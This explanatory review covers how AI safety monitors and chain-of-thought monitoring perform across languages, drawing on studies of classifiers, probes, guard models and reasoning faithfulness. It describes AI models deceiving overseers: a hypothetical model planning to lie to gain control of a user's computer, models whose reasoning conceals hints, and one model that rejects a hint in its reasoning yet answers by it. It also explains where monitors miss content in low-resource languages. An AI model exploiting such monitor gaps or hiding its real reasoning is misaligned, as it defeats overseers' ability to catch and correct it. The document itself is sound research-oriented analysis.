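The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers results in which models and people agreed more when choosing between two answers (kappa 0.49) than when scoring one answer by itself (0.31). Agreement on single answers was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. These results concern evaluation in general, but a safety monitor normally has to score single answers. The review also found work that applied a judge to several languages without checking its judgments against people's.

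### Whether refusals follow a language's resources

In the joint exercise, answers in other languages were usually somewhat less safe than answers in English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, which are well-resourced languages. On privacy, however, the English answers were worse than those in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. These results only loosely match what researchers generally expected in 2023, which was that AI models would become steadily less safe as a language's resources declined.

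*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests, which depends on safety training, and not whether monitors detect them. The researchers tested 16 models at various settings for how random their output is, making 61 configurations in all. They gave each configuration 315 requests in each of ten languages and collected ten answers to each, about 1.9 million answers in total.

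An average refusal rate can't distinguish a weak model from a hard set of prompts or a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the model is the student, the prompt is the question, and a safe answer is a correct one:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

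The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, and γ is the difficulty the language adds for all models. The term τ is the remaining gap specific to one prompt in one language. The factor α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

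Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = −1 and α = 1. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Javanese, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has a τ of 2 in Javanese, the chance falls to 38%. That last drop would barely change an average over all Javanese prompts.

The researchers couldn't determine from the data alone whether a language was hard or every prompt just happened to have a gap in that language. They therefore used 40 prompts with similar results across languages as fixed points, and assumed that most other gaps were small.

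They found that 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Those 22 were made up of all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models tended to follow the older pattern of being more vulnerable in low-resource languages, often doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

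Zhang and colleagues don't know why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. They checked whether it had failed to understand the questions, but found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of the Grok answers they audited, too few to explain the difference.

The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because many configurations are the same model with different settings. When each model was counted once, the reversal appeared in 6 of 16 models. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was also only about 3% overall, which leaves little room for differences between languages. But the reversal appeared again on a second set of prompts, in 22 of 53 configurations, this time including eight GPT configurations.

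A language's resource level still mattered in other ways. The gap was unusually large for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Answers to the same prompt also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable there. Some of the largest gaps came from bad translations, such as a Bengali prompt in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in the gaps.

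To see how much language matters, the researchers tried to predict whether an answer would be safe. Predictions based on language alone had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Those based on model configuration alone reached 0.70, and the full statistical model reached 0.94. Language therefore matters mostly in combination with a particular model and prompt, so ranking languages by resources is a poor substitute for testing the model one plans to use.

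All of these figures depend on grades from an AI judge, GPT-5.2. Two of the researchers checked its grades on 30 answers per language, with native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali and Google Translate for the other languages. Average agreement was perfect (kappa 1.0) in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, all checked through Google Translate, but only 0.80 in Thai and 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali. Machine translation may explain the difference, because a checker can't notice what the translation has lost, but 30 answers per language are too few to be sure.

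## What frontier developers test and publish by language

Outside researchers mostly see only a frontier model's answers. Its developer can also inspect the monitors, their training data and the traffic they screen, so it could measure the monitors' error rates in every language people use. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about their safeguards, but many of their multilingual results cover the model's refusals or general knowledge rather than the monitors.

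### How Anthropic screens Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's screening system. Anthropic wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. With help from its Claude models, Anthropic generated many artificial prompts and answers covering both permitted and forbidden material, varied their style and translated them into other languages. It then trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. The training data also included harmless questions from a contractor, so that the classifiers would block fewer legitimate requests.

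These classifiers have a narrow task. The first version screened for scientific knowledge that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not for insults or incitement. It stopped most deliberate attempts at misuse in Anthropic's tests, but it increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

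Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cheaper design with two stages:

1. As Claude processes a conversation, an activation probe turns its internal states into a score. This costs very little, because Claude has to compute those states anyway.
2. If the score is low, the check ends there, as it does for the vast majority of conversations.
3. If the score is high enough, a separate and more powerful classifier reads the prompt and the answer together.
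4. The system combines the probe's score with the classifier's and decides whether to block the exchange.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because the system checks flagged exchanges again instead of refusing them immediately. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

### How a weak language would affect each stage

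Neither announcement names the languages in the training data or gives an error rate for any of them. Some optimism is reasonable because many chemical names are similar across languages and a nerve agent is dangerous everywhere, so local meaning should matter less than it does for hate speech. Anthropic also seems to have translated both permitted and forbidden material, which HaloGuard's developers at first failed to do.

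The second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage, a probe, forwards 98% of harmful exchanges in English and 60% of those in language X, and the second stage catches 95% of what it receives in both languages. Overall recall is then 93% in English and 57% in X. Even a perfect second stage would raise recall in X only to 60%.

A weak probe can also cause the system to miss harmful content. In the new design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the second stage averages the logits of the probe and the classifier. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at a score of 50% and positive above it. Suppose the classifier gives a harmful exchange a score of 90% in both English and language X, while the probe gives it 60% in English and 5% in X. Averaging the logits gives a combined score of about 79% in English and 41% in X,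 so a 50% threshold would flag the exchange only in English.

| Invented example | Probe | Classifier | Average logit | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% (0.41) | 90% (2.20) | 1.30 | 79% |
| Language X | 5% (−2.94) | 90% (2.20) | −0.37 | 41% |

If the system blocks everything above 50%, it blocks the English exchange and lets the one in X through, even though the classifier was equally confident about both. (This assumes that a probe score of 5% is enough to send an exchange to the second stage. If it isn't, the classifier never reads the exchange in X at all.)

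Errors can also come from the probe's training labels. The researchers trained the probe to reproduce the scores of a larger classifier, so if that classifier scored harmful Yoruba content too low, the probe would learn to do the same. They used only about a quarter of the available examples because adding more didn't improve the probe's overall performance. A language with only a few hundred examples might still have benefited from the rest.

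The choice of threshold can also hide differences between languages. To compare designs fairly, the researchers calibrated each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. If 1% of those conversations were in language X, a system could meet that target while refusing 5% of harmless conversations in X and 0.05% of those in other languages, a hundredfold difference in wrongful refusals.

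A sample of 5,000 conversations is too small to measure wrongful refusals in most languages. If one conversation in a thousand were in Swahili, the sample would contain about five. A month of production traffic would be much better. Nearly all of it is harmless, so Anthropic could estimate wrongful refusals fairly well by counting how often the system blocks conversations in each language, with little labeling. Measuring recall would be more expensive because it requires harmful test items in each language and people who can check them.

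### Seven languages in one percentage

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a long report on its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards because anyone can use it. Anthropic has since released newer versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures below describe a recent model but not the latest.

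For the September card, Anthropic tested the models with harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It counted how often a model avoided helping with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. It ran the tests through the API (the interface for software developers) with no added instructions, and again with the instructions Claude receives on the Claude.ai website.

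| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, API | Safe answers, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Each figure pools all seven languages, and the closer it is to perfect, the less any one language can differ from it. If every language supplied the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's 94.67% could mean 96% in six languages and 86.7% in the seventh. Under the same assumption, its 99.53% on Claude.ai means that the worst language scored at least about 96.7%, even if the other six were perfect. The 0% for refusals of harmless requests means that such refusals were almost or entirely absent in every language.

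This is fairly reassuring for speakers of Hindi or Arabic who use Claude.ai. It isn't evidence about Burmese, Amharic or any other low-resource language, because none of the seven languages is low-resource. Anthropic notes in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

The scores also reflect a strict grading standard. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related harm-reduction advice. Anthropic counted many of these answers as failures because they contained procedural detail, even if they discouraged drug use. By contrast, the AI judge in the safety institutes' joint exercise often accepted an answer because it contained a warning. Two developers could therefore publish quite different safety rates for the same answers.

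### Refusals by the model and recall of the classifiers

Anthropic ran the seven-language tests without its production safeguards, so the table shows only how the model behaves by itself, not how well the classifiers work. A model and a monitor can perform very differently in the same language. For example, Fable 5.1 refused almost no harmless requests in Hindi, while HaloGuard flagged most of the harmless Hindi requests in a different test.

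The card does report recall for the classifiers that look for cyberattacks, and Fable 5.1's caught practically all the harmful examples. But Anthropic gives a single figure for all categories of harm, with no breakdown by language. Language may matter less here than elsewhere, since program code looks much the same whether its author speaks Korean or English. It could still matter when the purpose of a request decides whether it is acceptable, because users usually explain their purpose in ordinary language.

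How a developer collects test items can also hide a gap. For its tests on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to sample real traffic, which a language model then graded. If the probes tended to overlook Telugu conversations about finding vulnerabilities, few of those conversations would reach the test set, and the misses would not lower the classifiers' scores.

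OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 also describes two sets of safety tests that the company says "cover multiple languages". These tests, too, check the model's answers, so they don't measure a monitor's recall.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it is worth testing a model and its classifiers separately. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's model in several configurations before its release in November. In one of the tests, an early version rarely refused the requests when OpenAI's biology classifiers were off, but every version refused them with all production safeguards on. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request even without the classifiers. Before that update, if the classifiers had been weak in some language, there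 would have been almost no other protection against these requests.

Having both protections helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose the model answers 5% of harmful requests in English and the classifiers miss 5% of harmful answers. If the failures are unrelated, 0.25% of harmful requests get an answer that passes the classifiers. In language X, the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss half of harmful answers, so the rate is 5%, twenty times as high. It could be higher still, because the failures are probably related. If the model fails to refuse a request because it misunderstands a sentence, an activation probe may miss the request too, since it reads that model's internal states.

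### A guard model's scores in 14 languages

OpenAI has published scores by language for gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that did fairly well on Singapore's RabakBench. The model comes in two sizes, and both apply the operator's written policy. The scores below are from *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), at the longest of three reasoning settings.

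| Language | Larger model (120b) | Smaller model (20b) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 85.3% | 81.9% |
| Italian | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| Portuguese | 84.6% | 81.0% |
| French | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Indonesian | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Chinese | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| German | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| Japanese | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 82.8% | 78.8% |
| Arabic | 82.1% | 77.3% |
| Hindi | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| Bengali | 80.2% | 78.0% |
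| Swahili | 72.7% | 63.5% |
| Yoruba | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Average | 80.9% | 76.8% |

The larger model's scores in the first twelve languages are within about five points of one another. Swahili is 7.5 points below the lowest of them, and Yoruba is 20 points below it. These two languages lower the average by only 2.4 points, from 83.3% to 80.9%. The smaller model, which is cheaper to run, has a much larger gap between Bengali and Swahili. Letting the larger model reason for longer raised its score by 4.5 points in Yoruba and 1.5 points in Spanish, which narrowed the gap between them by 3 points but left most of it in place.

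However, these scores measure exam performance rather than moderation. They come from MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, law and medicine, professionally translated from English. OpenAI states that the results describe the model in a chat setting and don't directly assess how well it classifies content under a policy. A model could answer chemistry questions well in Swahili but miss insults that Swahili speakers use, and it might recognise a blunt threat in Yoruba despite failing a law exam in that language. Low scores are still a useful warning, because a guard that struggles with Yoruba exam questions will probably also struggle to apply a long policy to Yoruba posts. High scores are much weaker evidence that a guard works, as Burkert and colleagues' grammar test suggested.

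OpenAI tested classification but doesn't break the results down by language, so the report has no scores for moderation in Swahili, though it has Swahili scores for other tasks. In an internal test, the model had to label each text under several policies at once, and the larger version got every label right for 46.3% of the texts. On two older public sets of moderation examples, its F1 was 0.83 and 0.79.

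Two limitations that OpenAI lists matter particularly for low-resource languages. First, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers rarely have that many examples in Yoruba, so a model that works from a written policy may be the best option there, even if it is mediocre. Second, OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, is too slow and expensive to run on everything, so smaller, faster classifiers select what it checks. As with Anthropic's probe, if those classifiers had poor recall in a language, they would fail to pass on harmful posts that the larger model might have detected.

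### How the mix of languages changes overall recall

Suppose a developer's monitor has 95% recall in the languages the developer has tested and 50% in one it hasn't. The table shows what happens to 10,000 harmful items as the share in the untested language changes.

| Share of harmful items in the untested language | Missed in tested languages | Missed in the untested language | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
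| 3% | 485 of 9,700 | 150 of 300 | 93.65% |
| 30% | 350 of 7,000 | 1,500 of 3,000 | 81.5% |

If the language accounts for 3% of harmful items, overall recall is only 1.35 points below the 95% measured in the tested languages. Few readers of a system card would notice that difference, even though the monitor misses half of the harmful items in that language. In practice, the developer would report 95%, because it has no test items in the language.

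The share can also change quickly. If war broke out in a country where people use the untested language, the share might rise from 3% to 30% within weeks. Overall recall would fall by 12 points even though the monitor hadn't changed, and the developer's tests would still show 95%.

### The Frontier Model Forum's advice and the New Delhi commitments

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, issued a brief on testing for weapons-related knowledge and advanced cyberattacks. It recommends much of what the published figures lack. The Forum notes that safety can be worse outside English, but that it is unclear whether the model, the classifiers around it or both are responsible. It therefore advises developers to test the model and the finished product separately. A developer who finds that the model refuses well in Bengali but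 that the classifiers miss half of what gets through would then know to retrain the classifiers.

Since nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage:

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full |
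| 2 | Additional languages | Basic |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum level of safety, plus targeted research |

A tiered approach is sensible, but the brief doesn't assign languages to tiers or say what error rate would meet a minimum level of safety. The criteria for the first tier also favour languages with more resources, so the languages in which monitors are most likely to fail may get the least testing. The Forum partly recognises this and recommends broader coverage for tests of deliberate misuse, because people with bad intentions can choose any language.

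The brief also advises developers to validate AI judges separately in each language and cultural context before relying on them. It recommends reporting results by language, by type of harm, and by dialect or script where relevant, along with how often human raters disagreed. It warns against combining the results into a single score.

Tests for dangerous knowledge are also difficult because the danger of an answer depends on what the person could have found without it. The Forum wants developers to measure what is already available in each language, for instance by searching the web in that language. An answer that adds little for someone who can search in English might add much more for someone who reads only Amharic. The same answer is also more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

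All this is expensive, and each test needs people who know both the science and the language, which few do. The test questions can contain dangerous details, so every additional translator, translation service or annotation platform adds a risk of leaks, and export controls can restrict who may see the questions. Tests of the harms that Anthropic's classifiers were first built to stop are therefore likely to reach low-resource languages last.

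The brief's advice is not binding. It also mentions the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026. According to the Forum, signatories recognised the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. A company can do that without publishing an error rate for any language. The EU's rules for very large platforms are more demanding because they specify which figures a company has to publish and for which languages.

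## Monitoring a model's written reasoning in other languages

Besides screening prompts and answers, a developer can monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will lie to a user to gain full control of their computer, then asks the user for a password. The request alone may look harmless, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the plan. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues call the method effective for detecting misbehaviour but warn that changes in training could weaken it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use that model's reasoning, which The Stack covered in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

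Monitoring written reasoning only works if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers call faithfulness. The monitor must also understand the reasoning and recognise what is wrong with it. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a case where a model openly wrote that it was relying on a planted clue, and the monitor accepted this as reasonable. Language could affect both the reasoning and the monitor, but almost all research outside English has been about faithfulness.

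### Which language models reason in

Models often reason in a different language from the user's. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) collected about 14,000 samples of reasoning from 17 models, with prompts in 23 languages. When a model mixed languages, most of the words were usually English, though they were often Chinese for prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Models tended to translate parts of the question into a better-resourced language, or to quote the original and discuss it in another language. With Burmese prompts, an AI judge rated the mixed reasoning as fluent but less accurate, because it used words with the wrong meaning.

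Some models don't reason in the user's language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA and found no reasoning in Greek in 1,000 samples, even when the question was in Greek. *HealMed* (2026) describes a medical model that reasoned mostly in Japanese for 7 of 9 Japanese questions and in Chinese for all 15 Chinese ones, but in English for all 7 Thai ones.

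Asking a model to reason in the user's language often doesn't work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave models this instruction in 15 languages. One 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 87% of its reasoning in German when asked to, but only 17% in Bengali and 5% in French. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, the shares rose to 97%, 91% and 97%.

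But models often reason worse in the user's language. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the user's language on maths problems in nine languages. Switching from English lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 28.8% on average, and the loss was far greater in low-resource languages. Qwen3-8B, after extra training on English reasoning, solved 71% of one set of Swahili problems when it reasoned in English and 21% when it reasoned in Swahili.

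Training can change which language a model reasons in. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned their models partly on Greek reasoning, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, with little change in accuracy. A small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed, because retraining with a different random seed moved the score by as much as 7.7 points. Greek also has far more text online than Swahili, so the result may not carry over to Swahili. The training also created a new problem, because the models then followed explicit requests to think in English less than half the time.

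A model that reasons in English is easier to oversee with a monitor tested mainly in English. Even if the user writes in Yoruba and gets an answer in Yoruba, the monitor can read the reasoning in the language it handles best. But the monitor still depends on the model to understand the prompt. If the model misses a local insult, it won't mention an insult in its English reasoning, and a monitor that reads only that reasoning will miss it too.

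### A score of zero for switching languages

Google DeepMind has proposed a measure of reasoning that treats a change of language as a failure. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model give each sample two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning unaided, and coverage is whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. If the user asks in Chinese and the model reasons in English, legibility is 0, however clear the English is. Coverage can still be 4. (The detailed scoring guide allows partial credit for mixtures of languages.)

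The researchers assume that the user is the first person to check the reasoning. They also regard an unexpected language switch as an anomaly that a monitor should flag. But they acknowledge that the rule may not suit translation tasks, or models that reason mostly in one language whatever the task, and that a later version could accept any high-resource language.

Five models each averaged at least 97% of the maximum legibility score on difficult exams such as Humanity's Last Exam and the AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. But these exams are largely in English, so the rule about matching the question's language rarely mattered. The models that never reasoned in Greek would score close to zero for legibility on Greek questions, even if an English-speaking reviewer could follow every word.

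A developer who wanted a better score could train the model to reason in the user's language. This would help the user, but it might make the reasoning worse, as Barua and colleagues found, and move it from a language in which the developer has tested the monitor to an untested one. Emmons and colleagues advise against using their scores as a training target. Separate scores for the user's and the monitor's ability to read the reasoning would be more informative.

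### Reasoning that hides a hint

In May 2026, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues published *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, which tested the faithfulness of 16 models' reasoning in 13 languages. The researchers added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints pointed directly to a wrong answer, and others led to it through a short calculation. When a model chose the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning honestly showed the hint's influence. On average, it did not in 95.9% of cases.

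The 95.9% unfaithfulness rate covers only the questions on which models chose the hinted answer, so it doesn't measure how often hints misled them. If a model chose the hinted answer on 100 of 1,000 questions, about 96 of those answers would count as unfaithful, and the other 900 questions would not be counted. Models followed the complex hint less often than the simple one, but when they did follow it, their reasoning was still usually unfaithful.

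The researchers also counted more than silence as unfaithful. Some reasoning left the hint out and supported the wrong answer with altered arithmetic or false claims. Other reasoning mentioned the hint openly, then invented steps that made it appear to justify the answer. Onyame and colleagues attribute 67% of failures to invented procedures of this kind. A careful monitor might notice many of them, since the hint is there in the text, so 95.9% is not the share of cases that a monitor would miss. (The researchers call it a "deception rate", but the test can't establish intent.)

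Other cases would be much harder to catch. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, worked out the right answer to one question and called the hint nonsense in its reasoning, but still gave the hinted answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had nothing to flag.

Onyame and colleagues found the strongest failures in low-resource languages, but failure rates were close to 100% for most combinations of model and language. The average was 95.9%, so no language can be more than 4.1 points above it. Rates are also very high in English. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models English questions with three types of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases, and in nearly all cases for two of the three types. The two studies used different models and criteria,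 so the gap between 80% and 95.9% doesn't measure the effect of language. But most of the 95.9% probably reflects a general weakness of written reasoning that is also present in English.

### Changing one word of the reasoning

Five months later, in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported that reasoning can be more faithful in low-resource languages, which seems to contradict the earlier result. Without using hints, they tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning.

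The researchers took the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Half of the subjects mainly required knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half required reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic. The test worked as follows:

1. A model writes its reasoning and chooses an answer, to which it assigns a probability z.
2. Another model replaces one word of the reasoning with its opposite.
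3. The first model reads the altered reasoning and assigns its original answer a new probability, z′.
4. The researchers calculate the drop, log z − log z′.

If altering a reasoning step lowers the probability of the model's answer from 90% to 45%, the log probability drops by log 2, or about 0.69. A large drop means that the answer depended on the reasoning. If the probability stays at 90%, the model could evidently have reached its answer without that step.

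On knowledge questions, the one-word edit affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. An answer counted as affected if its probability fell by more than one percentage point. Far fewer answers actually changed, but the pattern was similar. Among questions that a model had answered validly in both languages, the edit changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were much closer, at 73 and 40, and the average drop in probability was almost unrelated to a language's resources.

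Resck and colleagues propose that models rely on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. If a model is asked in English which vitamin prevents scurvy, it may recall that it is vitamin C and ignore a mistake in its reasoning. If it is asked in Yoruba, it may fail to recall the fact and follow the mistaken reasoning instead. A model has to work out an algebra problem in any language, so how well-resourced the language is should matter less.

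The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Models were less confident in the languages where they relied more on reasoning. Within a single language, however, less confident answers didn't depend on reasoning any more than other answers did. Confidence also fell at about the same rate for both kinds of question, so lower confidence can't explain why only knowledge questions showed the trend.

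The study used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, which may be much more capable in Yoruba. The models produced valid reasoning and a valid answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones, so the Yoruba results come from a minority of attempts that may not be typical. The trend across resource levels also depends heavily on Swahili and Yoruba, which account for most of the range.

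The editing model also followed its instruction to change exactly one word less often in some languages, doing so in 67% of English cases but only about half of Bengali and Swahili cases. Among the edits that did so, reliance on the written reasoning for knowledge questions was still higher in lower-resource languages, but the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions halved and was no longer statistically significant. That difference held up better in a test that replaced all the reasoning with dots, which required no editing model.

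### Wrong numbers in school maths

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on school maths problems in 11 languages. They made the models reason in the language of the question, changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning, and counted how often the models gave the wrong number as their answer. The table shows five versions of DeepSeek-R1, built on Qwen and Llama models.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
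|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 56% | 57% | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 26% | 50% | 62% | 59% | 28% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 12% | 43% | 61% | 60% | 40% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 52% | 48% | 44% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 24% | 26% | 56% | 53% | 49% |

The larger models copied the mistake much less often in English than in Thai or Swahili. The two smallest models in the table show no such pattern. Qwen3-32B, a separate model, rarely copied the wrong number in English (2%) or Swahili (4%), possibly because its training data included these problems.

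The results for larger models seem to conflict with those of Resck and colleagues, who found almost no trend on reasoning questions. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cut models' reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer. With no written reasoning, models could solve about a fifth of the school problems in several high-resource languages, but they did much worse in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, early answers were rarely correct in any language. Easy maths in English may therefore work like a knowledge question, because the model can answer without writing down the steps.

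Relying on written reasoning also isn't always desirable. A model that notices a wrong number and corrects it will look less faithful in this test than one that copies it. Part of the difference between English and Swahili may arise because models are better at catching mistakes in English.

### Why both results can hold

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something that influenced it. Suppose an AI model assesses loan applications, and one file includes a note that the branch manager wants the loan approved. The model writes about the applicant's steady income and approves the loan. If someone changes "steady" to "unsteady", the model rejects the loan, so the answer depends on the reasoning. But without the note, the model might have written about the applicant's debts instead. In that case, the reasoning passes Resck and colleagues'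 test but fails Onyame and colleagues' test.

Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that even when a model's reasoning didn't mention a hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Some omissions may also be due to brevity. With one type of hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With the other types, more attempts made little difference.

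If a model can't reach an answer without its written reasoning, a monitor working in Yoruba can at least read steps that mattered, though it may still miss why the model took them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures even on tasks that a model couldn't do without written reasoning, so strong reliance on that reasoning doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work.

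Another way to test faithfulness is to compare what a model writes with what an activation probe detects. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, did this for maths problems, some of which had no solution. Qwen3-4B's written verdict on whether a problem could be solved matched the probe's in 69% of English cases and 73% of Greek ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two matched more often in English (54%) than in Greek (50%). The direction of the language effect therefore depends on the model as well as the test.

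### How often a monitor would catch it

None of these studies measures how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in each language, and nobody appears to have published such figures. A monitor could easily be worse at catching misbehaviour in a language where the model's reasoning is more faithful. In the invented example below, a model misbehaves 100 times in each language.

| Invented example | English | Language X |
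|---|---|---|
| Cases where the reasoning reveals the misbehaviour | 60 | 80 |
| Share of those that the monitor recognises | 90% | 40% |
| Cases caught | 54 | 32 |

The reasoning in X is more revealing, but the monitor catches fewer cases because it understands X poorly. If the model reasoned in English when prompted in X, the result could be quite different.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) comes closest to testing how detection varies by language. The study covers programs that detect made-up facts in models' answers to questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models answered much less accurately in the lower-resource languages, but the detectors' performance usually fell far less. This is mildly encouraging, though spotting a false fact is a different task from recognising a harmful plan in a page of reasoning.

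Yang and colleagues measured a monitor of reasoning but did not break down the results by language. They report that it was often oversensitive, with an oversensitivity score of 54.7% for Qwen3-14B's reasoning. The score is hard to interpret because it multiplies the share of all cases that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model resisted a misleading clue. Suppose clues sway a model in 20 of 100 cases, and a perfect monitor flags exactly those 20. It raises no false alarms, yet its oversensitivity score is 20% × 80%, or 16%. A comparison between languages would need to count false alarms and missed cases directly.

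OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments that developers could adapt to other languages. They could run the evaluations with prompts in Swahili or Burmese, record which language the model reasoned in, and have speakers of those languages check a sample of what the monitor flagged and what it let through.

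## Reading a model's internal states across languages

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so developers also monitor its internal states with activation probes. Probes could also be useful for low-resource languages because of cross-lingual transfer. If a model represents a threat similarly in Amharic and English, a probe trained only on English should flag it in both. Probes have scored almost perfectly on some tests of this transfer, but most of those tests were easy.

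### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state after each layer is a list of several thousand numbers. To train a linear probe, a developer picks a layer, records the states for some prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and fits one weight for each number in the list. The probe then calculates:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The term w · x means multiplying each number in the state by its weight and adding up the results. As before, σ turns the total into a probability. Fitting w and b takes only a few hundred labelled examples and very little computation, as Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

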